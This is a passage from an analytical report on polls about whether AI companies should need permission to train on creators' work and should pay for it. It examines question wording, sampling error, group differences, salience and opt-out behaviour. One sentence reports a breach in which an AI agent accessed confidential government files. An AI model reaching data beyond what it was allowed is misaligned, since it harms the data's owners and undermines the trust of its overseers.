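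The answer also depends on who would pay. The Cambridge poll asked about payment by companies. Talbot Mills's participants also wanted companies to pay, although some accepted that the cost might reach subscribers. None of these polls seems to have asked people whether they would pay more for a chatbot so that writers could be paid. A question like that, with a price in it, would almost certainly get less than 67% support.

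### Forced choices, agreement and question order

The clearest evidence that answer options matter comes from a question on AI regulation in general. In January 2026, Talbot Mills Research asked 2,010 Australians to choose between strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation, a balanced approach, and minimal rules. Strict rules got 36% and the balanced approach 53%. When the same survey removed the middle option, 69% chose strict regulation.

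RedBridge's permission question also lacked a middle option, at least as ARIA reports it. Some of the 78% would presumably have chosen a compulsory fee if they could, but how many is unknown. The regulation result shows that the number could be large, but the 33-point shift can't be assumed to apply to copyright, because people may have firmer views about ownership than about "balance".

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and policy, lists other ways a questionnaire can shape its results. One is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement is put forward, which helps whoever writes the statement. Asking whether a company "should still need permission" favours ARIA, and asking whether Britain should allow models to learn favours CCIA. The paper also warns against questions that present a simple trade-off between benefits and risks,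 because they leave out people who think the right rules could deliver the benefits while limiting the risks.

Earlier questions can also influence later answers. CCIA's announcement covers how often people use AI, then the time it saves them, then copyright. If Freshwater asked its questions in that order, respondents had just been thinking about how AI helps them when they reached the copyright questions. ARIA's poll also asked about a recent breach, in which one of OpenAI's AI agents got into confidential Australian government files, and 68% said it made them trust AI companies less. Respondents who heard about this before the copyright questions would have been less inclined to favour AI companies. Neither announcement gives the order of the questions, so these effects may not have occurred.

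Sponsors also decide when to publish. ARIA released its results more than two weeks after the interviews and, by Herd's account, a week after the chair and deputy chair of a parliamentary committee had told Australians that their copyright law wasn't working. The timing of a release can't change what respondents said, but a sponsor can withhold results it dislikes, so the polls that interest groups publish tend to support their case.

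### What the margin of error covers

ARIA gives a margin of error of about 3.3 points for RedBridge's sample of 1,524 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.5 points, so the design effect must be about (3.3/2.5)², or 1.7. After weighting, the sample was as precise as a random sample of about 900 people.

Weighting made the ARIA poll rather less precise. RedBridge surveyed about 50% more people for it than for a July 2026 poll with Accent Research, but both had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The July poll had 1,001 respondents and an effective sample of 857 (Accent Research, 2026). The Australia Institute's *Methodology Disclosure Statement* (2026) reports an effective sample of 1,497 for a RedBridge survey of 2,010 people, a design effect of about 1.3. The ARIA poll was weighted by housing tenure and personal income as well as the usual traits, and its panel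 may have had too few renters or people on low incomes, for example. The July poll set quotas in advance, which leaves less for the weights to correct.

None of this would overturn a result of 78% to 9%. But a margin of error doesn't include the effect of changing the answer options, which can be much larger. Removing one option moved Talbot Mills's figure by ten times ARIA's margin.

### The low figure from 2023

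RightsTech's *Just 42% of Polled Americans Think Artists Should Be Compensated* reported a 2023 poll by Global Strategy Group, a US polling firm, in which 42% believed that content creators should be compensated when AI uses their work. Later American polls found higher support for paying creators or publishers, between 57% and nearly 75%.

RightsTech doesn't give the question, the answer options, or the share who opposed payment or had no view. Its headline is about artists and their music, but the text is about content creators and their work, so it isn't clear what respondents were judging. The words "just" and "only" suggest that everyone outside the 42% opposed payment, which is very unlikely to be right.

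The most likely explanation is a large undecided group. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and many Americans had probably not yet thought about where its training data came from. Even in May 2024, 36% of YouGov's respondents had no view on training. If the same share had no view in 2023, then 42% supported payment and 22% opposed it. The poll may also have asked people to pick the few items that mattered most to them from a list that included compensation, a format that lowers the figure for every item.

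Sympathy for AI companies is a less likely explanation. In the same poll, only 12% said they would place more trust in companies that rely on AI than in companies that depend on people. The 42% is therefore weak evidence that most Americans opposed payment in 2023. It is equally weak evidence that support has grown since, although a campaigner could easily compare it with a later 57% or 75% to claim that it has.

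### Experiments on wording

Comparing polls from different countries and years can suggest that a word matters but can't show by how much. To measure the effect, a pollster has to split one sample at random, give each part a different version of the question and compare the answers. Any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on consent or payment for training data.

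The closest study to a test of "learn from" against "copy" in poll questions is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. The articles described either a language model or a recommendation system, with or without human-like terms. Another packet compared AI to nuclear weapons. The study is relevant to the dispute over "learn", but the researchers changed what people read beforehand and measured their views of AI in general, so the results don't show how many people would switch sides on permission if the question's wording changed.

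A second method would suit the Australian dispute better. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of rules whose features vary at random. Comparing many packages lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. The packages covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and the researchers randomised the order of these topics so that it could not consistently favour one of them. A similar experiment on training data could vary whether owners can refuse, who pays, how much, and whether foreign artists get a share. The results would show whether people who say they want permission would give it up for a fee, and at what price.

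Pollsters could test the effect of wording cheaply. They need about 390 people for each version in a simple random sample, or about 670 with a design effect of 1.7, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings. RedBridge's 1,524 respondents would have been enough to compare a question that offered a compulsory fee with one that didn't. YouGov's 9,816 respondents in March 2026 would have been enough to test three different verbs and detect differences of only five points.

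## How views differ between groups

A national majority for permission or payment can hide groups that disagree, such as young people, supporters of one party or people who use chatbots every day. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports an Australian poll by RedBridge in which 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies must ask permission first. Support was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. The gaps between groups could still be wide. If men and women each made up half the sample, 65% support in one group and 91% in the other would also average 78%.

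A December 2025 YouGov poll in Britain for Diffusion, a research organisation that favours stronger AI rules, found a comparable result. Respondents chose between restricting the use of copyrighted or public data unless creators give permission and receive compensation, and allowing companies lawful access to keep Britain competitive. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 70% chose the restriction and 17% chose access. The question combines permission and payment, but it does include the industry's argument about competitiveness.

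### Party

In May 2024, 48% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats told YouGov that they would forbid AI companies to train on the open internet, while 21% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats would allow it. If each party made up about a third of the 12,876 respondents, the margin of error on the five-point gap would be roughly three points, so the gap is probably real. It is too small to make training data a partisan issue.

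There seems to be no newer breakdown by party on this question, but Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys show how far apart the parties are. In the table, heavy users are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| Group | Government has done too little to regulate AI | AI will harm privacy and data security | AI will harm the creative arts |
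|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Republicans | 58% | 65% | 40% |
| Aged 18–29 | 74% | 72% | 53% |
| Aged 65 and over | 70% | 64% | 32% |
| Heavy AI users | 63% | 69% | 41% |
| Non-users | 71% | 68% | 41% |

The first two columns come from June and July, and the third comes from February and March. Because the groups are small, a gap between the parties has to exceed about 7 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold is about 10 points between heavy users and non-users, and about 11 between the youngest and the oldest. The 22-point party gap on regulation is therefore well outside sampling error, while the 9-point gaps on privacy and the arts are only just outside it.

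Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively more than Republicans did. People tend to trust the government less when the other party runs it, and YouGov's poll dates from Joe Biden's presidency. If YouGov repeated its question now, Democrats would probably be at least as opposed to open-internet training as Republicans. That is a guess based on related questions, and the Human Artistry Campaign's March 2026 poll still found bipartisan support for copyright protection.

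*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 Americans and found strong concern among both Republicans and Democrats about AI companies misusing personal data. A sample that small could easily have missed a gap between the parties as large as the one Annenberg found.

For Britain, Stone gives no party figures on copyright, but he does for a question on whether to "rein in" billionaires or support business to drive growth. Among Green voters, 90% chose to rein in billionaires, as did 62% of Labour voters and 55% of voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, while Conservatives split 47% to 49%. If any party's voters sided with AI companies on copyright, Conservatives would be the most likely to, though someone can support business and still think companies should pay for what they use.

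### Age, sex, education and ethnicity

Age seems to make little difference to views on payment. InPublishing reported that Cambridge University Press & Assessment found similar views across all age groups and regions in its YouGov poll. Cambridge's announcement gave no figures by age, so age groups could still differ by several points.

General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to views on consent and payment, because the age pattern differs between countries. In Stone's British survey, 63% of people aged 18–24 were concerned about AI, compared with 58% of those aged 35–44 and 78% of those aged 55 and over. Younger Americans were more pessimistic than older ones in Annenberg's latest survey, where 47% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Different survey questions may account for some of the contrast. Worries about jobs may explain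 more of it, since 69% of Americans under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of the oldest group.

The 21-point age gap on the creative arts is well outside sampling error, but it may not mean that young Americans side more firmly with artists on training data, because they also think slightly better of how AI companies behave. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 13% of adults under 30 believed that AI companies always have permission to use copyrighted material, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over.

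Women are warier of AI than men. In Stone's survey, 25% of men and 13% of women were excited about AI, and 58% of men and 69% of women were concerned about privacy. Both gaps are about twice as large as sampling error could explain. Pollsters seem not to have published separate results for men and women on permission or payment, apart from the Australian floor of 65%. Women probably favour permission somewhat more than men, but the size of the difference is unknown.

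Education has a clearer effect on whether people have an opinion than on which side they take. American graduates were more certain than non-graduates about how the copyright lawsuits would end, but in both groups more people expected the copyright owners to win than to lose. In Britain, graduates were more likely to be excited about AI than people who left school at 16 or earlier (25% against 15%), but most graduates were still concerned (63%, against 72% of non-graduates).

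The widest demographic gap on training data itself in any of these polls is between ethnic groups. Stone reports that British respondents from ethnic minorities were 10 to 14 points more permissive than white respondents on five policy questions, including copyright. The survey recruited 250 Black British and 250 South-East Asian adults to allow such comparisons, and a 10-point gap is probably larger than chance would produce. Even so, moving 14 points from one side to the other would turn 70% to 17% into 56% to 31%, leaving the same side ahead. Ethnic minority respondents were also far more likely to have used AI tools (80% against 57%), which may explain part of their permissiveness.

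### People who use AI

The widest gap in the general public is between people who use AI and people who don't. In Freshwater's poll for CCIA, net support for letting models learn from public online content was +37 among users and about −35 among everyone else. CCIA forecasts that support will grow as more people use AI, but this follows only if using AI changes people's minds. The gap could instead exist because supporters took up AI sooner.

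If using AI caused the whole 72-point gap, every 10-point rise in the share of voters using it would add about 7 points to national net support, but the same rise would add nothing if the gap existed only because supporters adopted AI earlier.

Some of the gap between AI users and non-users must come from differences in age and party support. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported another Freshwater poll in which 66% of British voters, and 82% of those under 35, had used AI assistants. Labour supporters used them more than supporters of any other major party.

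National opinion has also not improved as AI use has spread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss study that surveyed people in two waves, found lower acceptance in the second. Neither result rules out that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because bad news about AI could have outweighed that effect. But British answers on scraping hardly changed in sixteen months, which seems unlikely if the effect is strong.

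Using AI also doesn't seem to ease the worries most closely related to complaints about training data. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of heavy users and 68% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm privacy, and 41% of each group expected it to harm the creative arts. Heavy users were more likely to expect AI to help the arts (29%, compared with 17% of non-users), mainly because fewer of them were unsure (6%, compared with 20%).

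The gap between users and non-users is wider on general questions about AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 26% of weekly users and 56% of non-users saw AI as a risk to society. Many frequent users are still worried. Stone sorted Britons into six groups by attitude and found that one group, about 16% of adults, combined heavy use (82% had used AI tools) with deep concern (81%). This group was highly educated and favoured strong rules.

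Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations, checking whether those who start using AI then change their views. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026 and asked about their AI use both times, so it has the necessary data, but its published tables don't include the comparison. On present evidence, most of the gap CCIA found probably comes from supporters adopting AI sooner. Using AI may still have some effect on answers to the specific question CCIA asked, because people who rely on a chatbot have a reason to want it to keep learning.

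### People who build AI

AI practitioners, who depend on training data for their work, are more willing than the public to use it without consent. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, by Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin, surveyed both the public and 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI about training without explicit informed consent. Of the practitioners, 64% were against it and 31% in favour, compared with 90% and 4% of the public.

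The 26-point gap in opposition has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see finding and contacting every data owner as slow and expensive. They also point to a conflict of interest, since faster research can bring practitioners higher pay or promotion. Even so, about two in three practitioners rejected the way their industry gets most of its data.

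The study is limited more by how it recruited people than by its size. Loakman and Lin sent the survey to email lists at the lead author's university and to industry contacts, and posted it on social media and Reddit. They also used SurveySwap, a site where people who need respondents fill in one another's surveys, and encouraged participants to share the survey. The sample was therefore self-selected, and people with strong feelings about AI had the most reason to answer. More than half of the respondents were millennials, and most were European. Among the public respondents, 30% worked in technology outside AI, but their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's.

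Loakman and Lin compare their results with Pew's, which gives an idea of how skewed their samples are. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 AI experts, and 17% of the adults and 56% of the experts expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The corresponding shares in Loakman and Lin's study were 10% and 33%. Country and date may account for part of the difference, but both of their samples look unusually pessimistic, especially the practitioners.

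If critics of the industry were more likely to respond, the 64% overstates opposition among people who build AI, and the true gap between them and the public could be wider than 26 points. The 90% is probably also too high, which would narrow the gap. The study is good evidence that practitioners are more permissive than the public, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to either group as a whole. It also can't show what people at the large AI companies think, because academic respondents outnumbered industry professionals about two to one.

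### Writers and artists

Creators have the most at stake, and nearly all of them want developers to ask permission, but they disagree about what should happen next. *FicSim* (2025), a paper on a dataset of fan fiction, cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% of authors opposed AI training on their work without explicit consent. This is consistent with the British authors' survey, in which 91% were open to training if they had given permission. Most authors in both surveys object to how companies took the work, and far fewer seem to object to training whatever the terms.

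Among the British authors who knew that AI companies had used their work, only 7% had given permission, Publishers Weekly reported. The survey was large enough to make sampling error very small, but writers who were not worried about AI were probably less likely to reply.

Of the writers surveyed, 81% would welcome a collective licence and 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out, so at least 53% must want a collective licence that individual writers can leave. The Australian focus groups, by contrast, were content with a radio-style fee that would take away the artist's right to refuse. Unlike most of these writers, the public seems to care mainly that creators get paid.

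Opting out of a scheme run by the writers' own society is very different from using an opt-out offered by an AI company. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, quotes a participant who doubted that companies would respect an opt-out. Another thought a model trained on a "consensual dataset" would be more ethical, and compared training on stolen work to tracing, which fan artists condemn when it is done without permission or credit. These interviews can't show how common such views are, but the distrust helps explain why creators in Britain fought the government's opt-out proposal so hard.

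Visual artists are more divided about payment than the British authors. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analysed survey answers from 252 practising artists in the United States, most of them painters and photographers. The most common combination of views, held by 18 people, was that AI threatens jobs, is useful, requires disclosure and should leave ownership with the artist. These 18 would donate their own work as training data, as would ten others who saw no threat. At least 11% of the sample would give their work away, while other artists wanted a share of the revenue.

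The artists gave 137 different combinations of answers about jobs, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment, so a single scheme is unlikely to satisfy all of them. One artist argued that companies had "no right to profit" from copyrighted work, and another proposed a tax on using AI art trained on other people's pictures. A third artist was still unsure but thought there should be a financial contribution.

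Among artists who had tried AI art models, 29.7% saw AI as both a threat and a benefit, compared with 10.9% of those who hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, and Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein take it as a sign that experience produces more nuanced views. But artists who already saw some benefit may have been more willing to try the tools, and the same doubt applies to CCIA's users.

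For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 visual artists and designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation. They concluded that these demands, which campaigners often present as a package, are less straightforward in practice than they sound. They also cite research showing that creative workers will accept less money in return for credit. Creators who agree in a poll that companies should treat them fairly may therefore want different deals, with some willing to trade pay for credit and others wanting a share of the revenue.

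Kyi and colleagues define consent as freely given and informed, but informed consent is hard to get when the technology changes quickly. An illustrator who agreed to training in 2021, when image generators were crude, could not have known that later models would compete for the same commissions. The freelance writers who won at the US Supreme Court in 2001 had a similar complaint about electronic databases. Creators may also become more favourable to training if licences start to pay well.

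Consent would have to be renewable to keep up with the technology. FicSim asked each fan-fiction writer individually for permission and let them withdraw it later. A dataset's owner can delete a story, but a company can't easily remove it from a model already trained on it, so a creator who withdraws permission can usually only keep the work out of later models.

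## How much the issue matters to voters and users

Most voters, unlike writers and artists, have no direct stake in training data. They can tell a pollster that AI companies should ask permission and never think about the subject again. Politicians watch an issue's salience, the weight people give it compared with other issues, at least as closely as they watch support, because they can safely ignore a majority that won't punish them for it.

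### Agreeing and caring in Australia

In January 2026, Talbot Mills Research asked 2,010 Australians how concerned they were about each of 17 possible problems with AI. Copyright issues from AI training ranked 14th, with 72% very or moderately concerned. AI-generated misinformation and criminal misuse tied for first at 84%, and inequality came last at 66%.

The top and bottom items on that list are only 18 points apart, and even the bottom one concerned about two thirds of respondents. Respondents could express concern about every item without having to choose between them. Copyright's rank is also partly arbitrary, because it tied at 72% with exam cheating and the use of AI for companionship. The share who were "very concerned" separates the worries a little better, at 51% for misinformation, 46% for job losses and 35% for copyright. Only inequality scored lower than copyright.

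Talbot Mills also asked people to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. The results are in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) by Safe AI Campaign, a group that campaigns for stronger rules. Job losses came first with 22%, followed by misinformation and privacy with 15% each, criminal misuse with 11% and loss of control with 10%. Harm to creativity and intellectual property, including the copying of artists' work, got 1%, or about 20 people. Its share was also 1% in August 2025, two months before the government publicly ruled out a text and data mining exception for AI.

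The share of people with a grievance about training data is probably larger than 1%, perhaps several times larger, because each person gave only their main worry. Someone who fears for illustrators may have answered "jobs", and someone who objects to Meta training on family photos may have answered "privacy". Even so, the share is far below 72%.

Among Australians surveyed, 74% were concerned about AI-made content replacing the work of musicians and artists, barely more than were concerned about copyright. But 41% were very concerned about replacement, compared with 35% for copyright. Australians seem to care more about what happens to artists than about how AI models are trained.

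Concern about copyright fell from 75% in August 2025 to 72% in January 2026, while concern about AI's environmental effects rose from 66% to 69%. Changes this small could be mostly chance.

In the open question, ten times as many people named loss of control as named creativity and intellectual property. On the list, however, "The risk of AI becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it" came 16th of 17, below copyright. The word "conscious" may have put some people off the listed version. The open question is better evidence of what is on people's minds, and it suggests that Australians worry more about runaway AI than about copyright, though a copyright campaigner could use the list to argue the opposite.

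### Rankings in the United States and Britain

American pollsters don't seem to have included training data in any ranking of AI worries in 2026. The closest item is the creative arts, one of 13 areas in Annenberg's survey. 43% of respondents expected AI to harm the arts, ranking them seventh behind privacy (69%), children's online safety (61%), jobs (58%), the accuracy of news (51%), the environment and mental health.

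In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Inaccurate information was cited by 18%, loss of control by 17% and misuse by 11%. New Space Economy's (2025) summary of the same results also lists job loss, at 9%. Pew doesn't mention copyright in its account of the main reasons.

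The table sets these results side by side. The first three columns of figures come from 2026 and the last from 2025.

| Worry | Australia: concerned, from a list (rank of 17) | Australia: named as biggest risk | US: expect AI to do harm (Annenberg) | US: main reason for seeing high risk (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% (1st) | 15% | 51% | 18% |
| Privacy | 82% (3rd) | 15% | 69% | not reported |
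| Jobs | 77% (7th) | 22% | 58% | 9% |
| Children | 76% (9th) | no category | 61% | not reported |
| Copyright or the arts | 72% (14th) | 1% | 43% | not reported |
| Environment | 69% (15th) | 2% | 48% | not reported |
| Loss of control | 68% (16th) | 10% | not asked | 17% |

Pew's percentages cover only people who see high risks. As a share of all adults, the 17% becomes about 10%, the same as in Australia. Job loss becomes about 5%, far below Australia's 22%. This is perhaps because Pew asked about risks to society, and many people think of losing a job as a personal risk. The American figure for job loss would probably be higher now, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey a year later, reports that worry about job loss is rising.

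AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 what the government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported little difference between the parties on either. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. These answers were prompted, so they have the same weakness as the Australian list, but loss of control also ranks high when people are not prompted.

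Data centres show how an issue can quickly gain salience. The rise in American opposition that Annenberg found in 2026 came entirely from strong opposition, which grew from 31% to 44%. People can see a data centre from the road, and 38% of Americans expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. Australians, who have debated the issue less, were almost evenly split in May 2026, when 40% opposed a local data centre and 37% supported one. Talbot Mills Research found that 35% didn't know what a data centre was. The collection of training data is less visible, because a copied blog post stays where it was and the blogger usually never finds out.

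British evidence is thinner, and no 2026 poll there seems to rank copyright against other AI worries. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 69% of 2,000 people were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, and 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates. The survey concerned work, so it can't show whether jobs matter more to Britons than other issues, such as children's safety. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), only 37% trust companies that use AI on data privacy, and about half doubt that the benefits are worth the environmental costs. In the 2025 survey by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute, the main barriers to using generative AI were lack of trust (38%), privacy and data security (32%) and ethical worries (28%). Some people with ethical worries may have been thinking of books used without permission, but the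 category is too broad to tell.

### AI against everything else

All these rankings compare one AI worry with another, but voters also weigh AI against rent, immigration and hospitals. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and people can give more than one answer. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The closest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology", which got 1% that month and no more than that in any month since March. Some people worried about AI may have said "unemployment" instead, but that also got 1%.

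In the same month, a poll of 1,502 registered American voters found that AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that the sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose failed campaign for Congress made him a leading target of the AI industry. Bores would presumably have preferred a high ranking, which makes the low one more believable. Complaints about training data are therefore a small part of an issue that most voters rank near the bottom.

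Training data could become more important to the public within a year, as data centres did, but no poll suggests that this has begun.

### RedBridge's question about votes

One poll appears to show the opposite. In October 2026, RedBridge asked Australians whether they would be more or less likely to support a political party that kept the rule that AI companies need permission. According to ARIA, 52% would be more likely and 14% less likely. The net figure was positive among voters for the governing Labor party (+46), the Greens (+43), the conservative Coalition (+36) and the right-wing populist One Nation (+29). Taken literally, this would make copyright one of the most powerful issues in Australian politics.

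RedBridge's other results suggest that people's answers didn't reflect how they would vote. Only 9% wanted to change the law, yet 14% said they would be less likely to support a party that kept it, so at least 5% of the sample would mark a party down for keeping a law they hadn't said they wanted to change. And while 78% wanted to keep the law, only 52% said that keeping it would make them more likely to support a party, so at least a third of the law's supporters didn't say it would affect their vote in that way.

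Questions of this kind tend to exaggerate an issue's effect on votes. The pollster names a single issue, so respondents briefly think only about that one. Many people also answer "more likely" to repeat that they like the policy. And the answer doesn't show how much more likely they are. A voter whose chance of supporting Labor goes from 90% to 91% gives the same answer as one who goes from 10% to 60%.

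A party also gains nothing from people who were going to vote for it anyway, and the highest net figure came from Labor's own voters. Labor's prime minister had already backed artists' control in July, so some of them were probably just agreeing with their own side. If the other parties took the same position, the issue would not change anyone's vote, however strongly people felt.

A hypothetical example shows how a large poll lead can translate into a small gain in votes. Suppose a party has 35% of the vote and is the only one promising to keep the rule. If 52% of everyone else is "more likely" to support it, that is about 34% of the electorate. If one in fifty of those people actually switches, the party gains 0.7 points. If it also loses one in fifty of the 14% of its own voters who are "less likely" to support it, it loses 0.1 points, for a net gain of 0.6. That could decide a close seat,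 which matters to party strategists, but it is far smaller than the 38-point lead in the poll. Nobody has measured the actual switching rate. Only 1% of Australians named creativity and intellectual property as AI's biggest risk, which suggests that one in fifty is, if anything, too high.

A conjoint experiment would be a better test. Respondents would choose between two imaginary parties with different positions on copyright, health, tax and housing, so they would have to weigh copyright against the other issues, as voters do in an election. Australian pollsters don't seem to have tried this.

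### The American midterms

AI featured in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections. A month before the vote, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races. Pollsters' headline findings that autumn concerned human survival, independent safety standards and keeping AI under human control. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Days before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

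Training data was in none of these headlines, and judging by what pollsters and reporters chose to cover, it probably played little part in the campaign. A candidate in a district with many musicians or screenwriters could well have raised it, and a count of campaign advertisements would be better evidence.

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An American who cared most about training data would have had no obvious party to vote for.

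### What people do when a platform trains on their posts

Behaviour is a second test of how much people care, because acting takes effort. The largest case is Meta's training on Europeans' public posts. Meta first announced the plan in 2024 and, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, sent 2 billion notifications and emails linking to an opt-out form. It then delayed the training, according to its own *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). In April 2025 it announced that it would start on 27 May with posts and comments by everyone who had not objected, according to Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Meta excluded private WhatsApp conversations.

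Meta doesn't seem to have published how many people objected, so discussion of "low opt-out rates" rests on an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, because people tend to keep default settings and most don't read notices about terms.

Some of the steps before an objection, such as hearing about the plans, are easier to measure. The privacy group noyb, which was considering a class action against Meta, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 27% had not heard of Meta's plans to train AI on user data. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. People forget notices they have seen, so these figures understate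 how many people saw them. But someone who can't remember a notice is very unlikely to have considered it and decided to agree.

Seven percent of respondents wanted Meta to use their data, including 10% of men and 4% of women. The other 93% includes indifferent people as well as angry ones, because people who don't care have no reason to say they *want* a company to use their data, and saying no takes no effort. noyb also applied the German result to 274 million European users and estimated that 68.5 million had never heard of the change. The percentage it reported would give 74 million, and Germans may be better or worse informed about privacy than other Europeans.

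If, as the survey found, 73% of users had heard of the plans and 93% didn't say they wanted them, at least 66% were in both groups. If 5% of users objected, a figure chosen only for illustration, then at most one in thirteen of the people in both groups did so.

Users of other services have since faced similar choices. In autumn 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats of consumer users who left a setting switched on, and LinkedIn began using European members' profiles and posts unless they opted out. Neither company seems to have published a refusal rate, which only the companies can count. They have more reason to publish a very low rate than a high one, so the lack of published figures is weak evidence that the rates are not negligible.

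### The price of data, and leaving

Economists also measure in money how much people value their data. In privacy experiments, people's willingness to accept (the smallest payment for which they would give up personal information) has generally been much higher than their willingness to pay (the most they would spend to protect it). People have also handed over personal details for small, immediate rewards.

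This matters for the choice between opt-in and opt-out. Under an opt-in rule, users hold the right and a company has to offer something they will accept, whereas under an opt-out rule, users have to spend time to get the right back. The same person might refuse €50 to let Meta train on ten years of posts but never spend five minutes on the opt-out form. Neither choice shows the true value that person places on the right, and the law partly determines which choice a company sees. These experiments mostly concerned data such as shopping records and contact details, and researchers still need to test whether people treat AI training in the same way.

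Leaving a platform is much harder than filling in a form, so it is stronger evidence that users care. In mid-2024, as news spread of Meta's plans to train AI on users' posts, hundreds of thousands of people joined Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bars AI-generated images. That was a large influx for a small site, but Instagram has billions of users, and many of the artists presumably kept their accounts there because their customers hadn't moved.

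Worried people also keep using AI. In Talbot Mills's January survey, 52% of Australian AI users thought AI was moving too fast. The share of AI users who used it every day rose from 38% to 41% in five months.

### Indifference or resignation

People who don't object may not care, or they may care but believe that objecting is pointless. In a simple model, people who know they can object do so if *v* × *q* is greater than *c*, where *v* is how much they mind the training, *q* is how likely they think an objection is to work, and *c* is the effort of objecting. Indifferent people have a low *v* and resigned people have a low *q*, but neither group objects, so opt-out rates can't be used to distinguish them.

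There is good reason for *q* to be low. Europeans who object still can't stop Meta from using photos of them on other people's accounts. Hamburg's data protection authority advises them, in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), to ask those people to object too or to delete the pictures. Users must also object separately for each account unless their accounts are linked. Late objections can't undo earlier training, as Iceland's government warned in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (Ísland.is). Meta says that the form is easy to find and use and that the company honours every objection, including those from 2024, according to Kobie's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*.

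Distrust lowers *q* further, because few people who think a company pursues profit at any cost would expect its objection form to do much. When Talbot Mills asked Australians which view was closer to their own, 62% said AI companies were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost, and 28% said they were probably working hard on guardrails.

The evidence that people are indifferent comes mainly from open-ended questions, where they could name any worry and almost nobody named copying. Resignation can't easily explain this, because people who feel powerless to stop AI from copying their work can still tell a pollster that it is the biggest risk, just as many Australians named job losses that they can do little to prevent.

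The explanation may differ between copyrighted work and personal data. Most people own no work they could imagine selling to an AI company, so indifference is the simpler explanation for copyright. Resignation probably plays a larger part for personal posts and photos, because people name privacy unprompted and have a poor opinion of the companies. Inattention may matter more than either, at least in Germany, where more than half of users couldn't remember a notice.

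A platform could test whether users are indifferent or resigned to AI training on their data by showing everyone a screen with two equally large buttons, "allow" and "refuse", and promising that an independent auditor would check that refusals worked. Indifferent users would press either button to get rid of the screen, and resigned users would refuse. If most people refused, lawmakers could expect a switch from opt-out to opt-in to please many voters who had never asked for it. They could expect little pressure from those voters beforehand, because resigned people write to their representatives no more often than indifferent people do.

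## How creators turned opinion into political pressure in Britain

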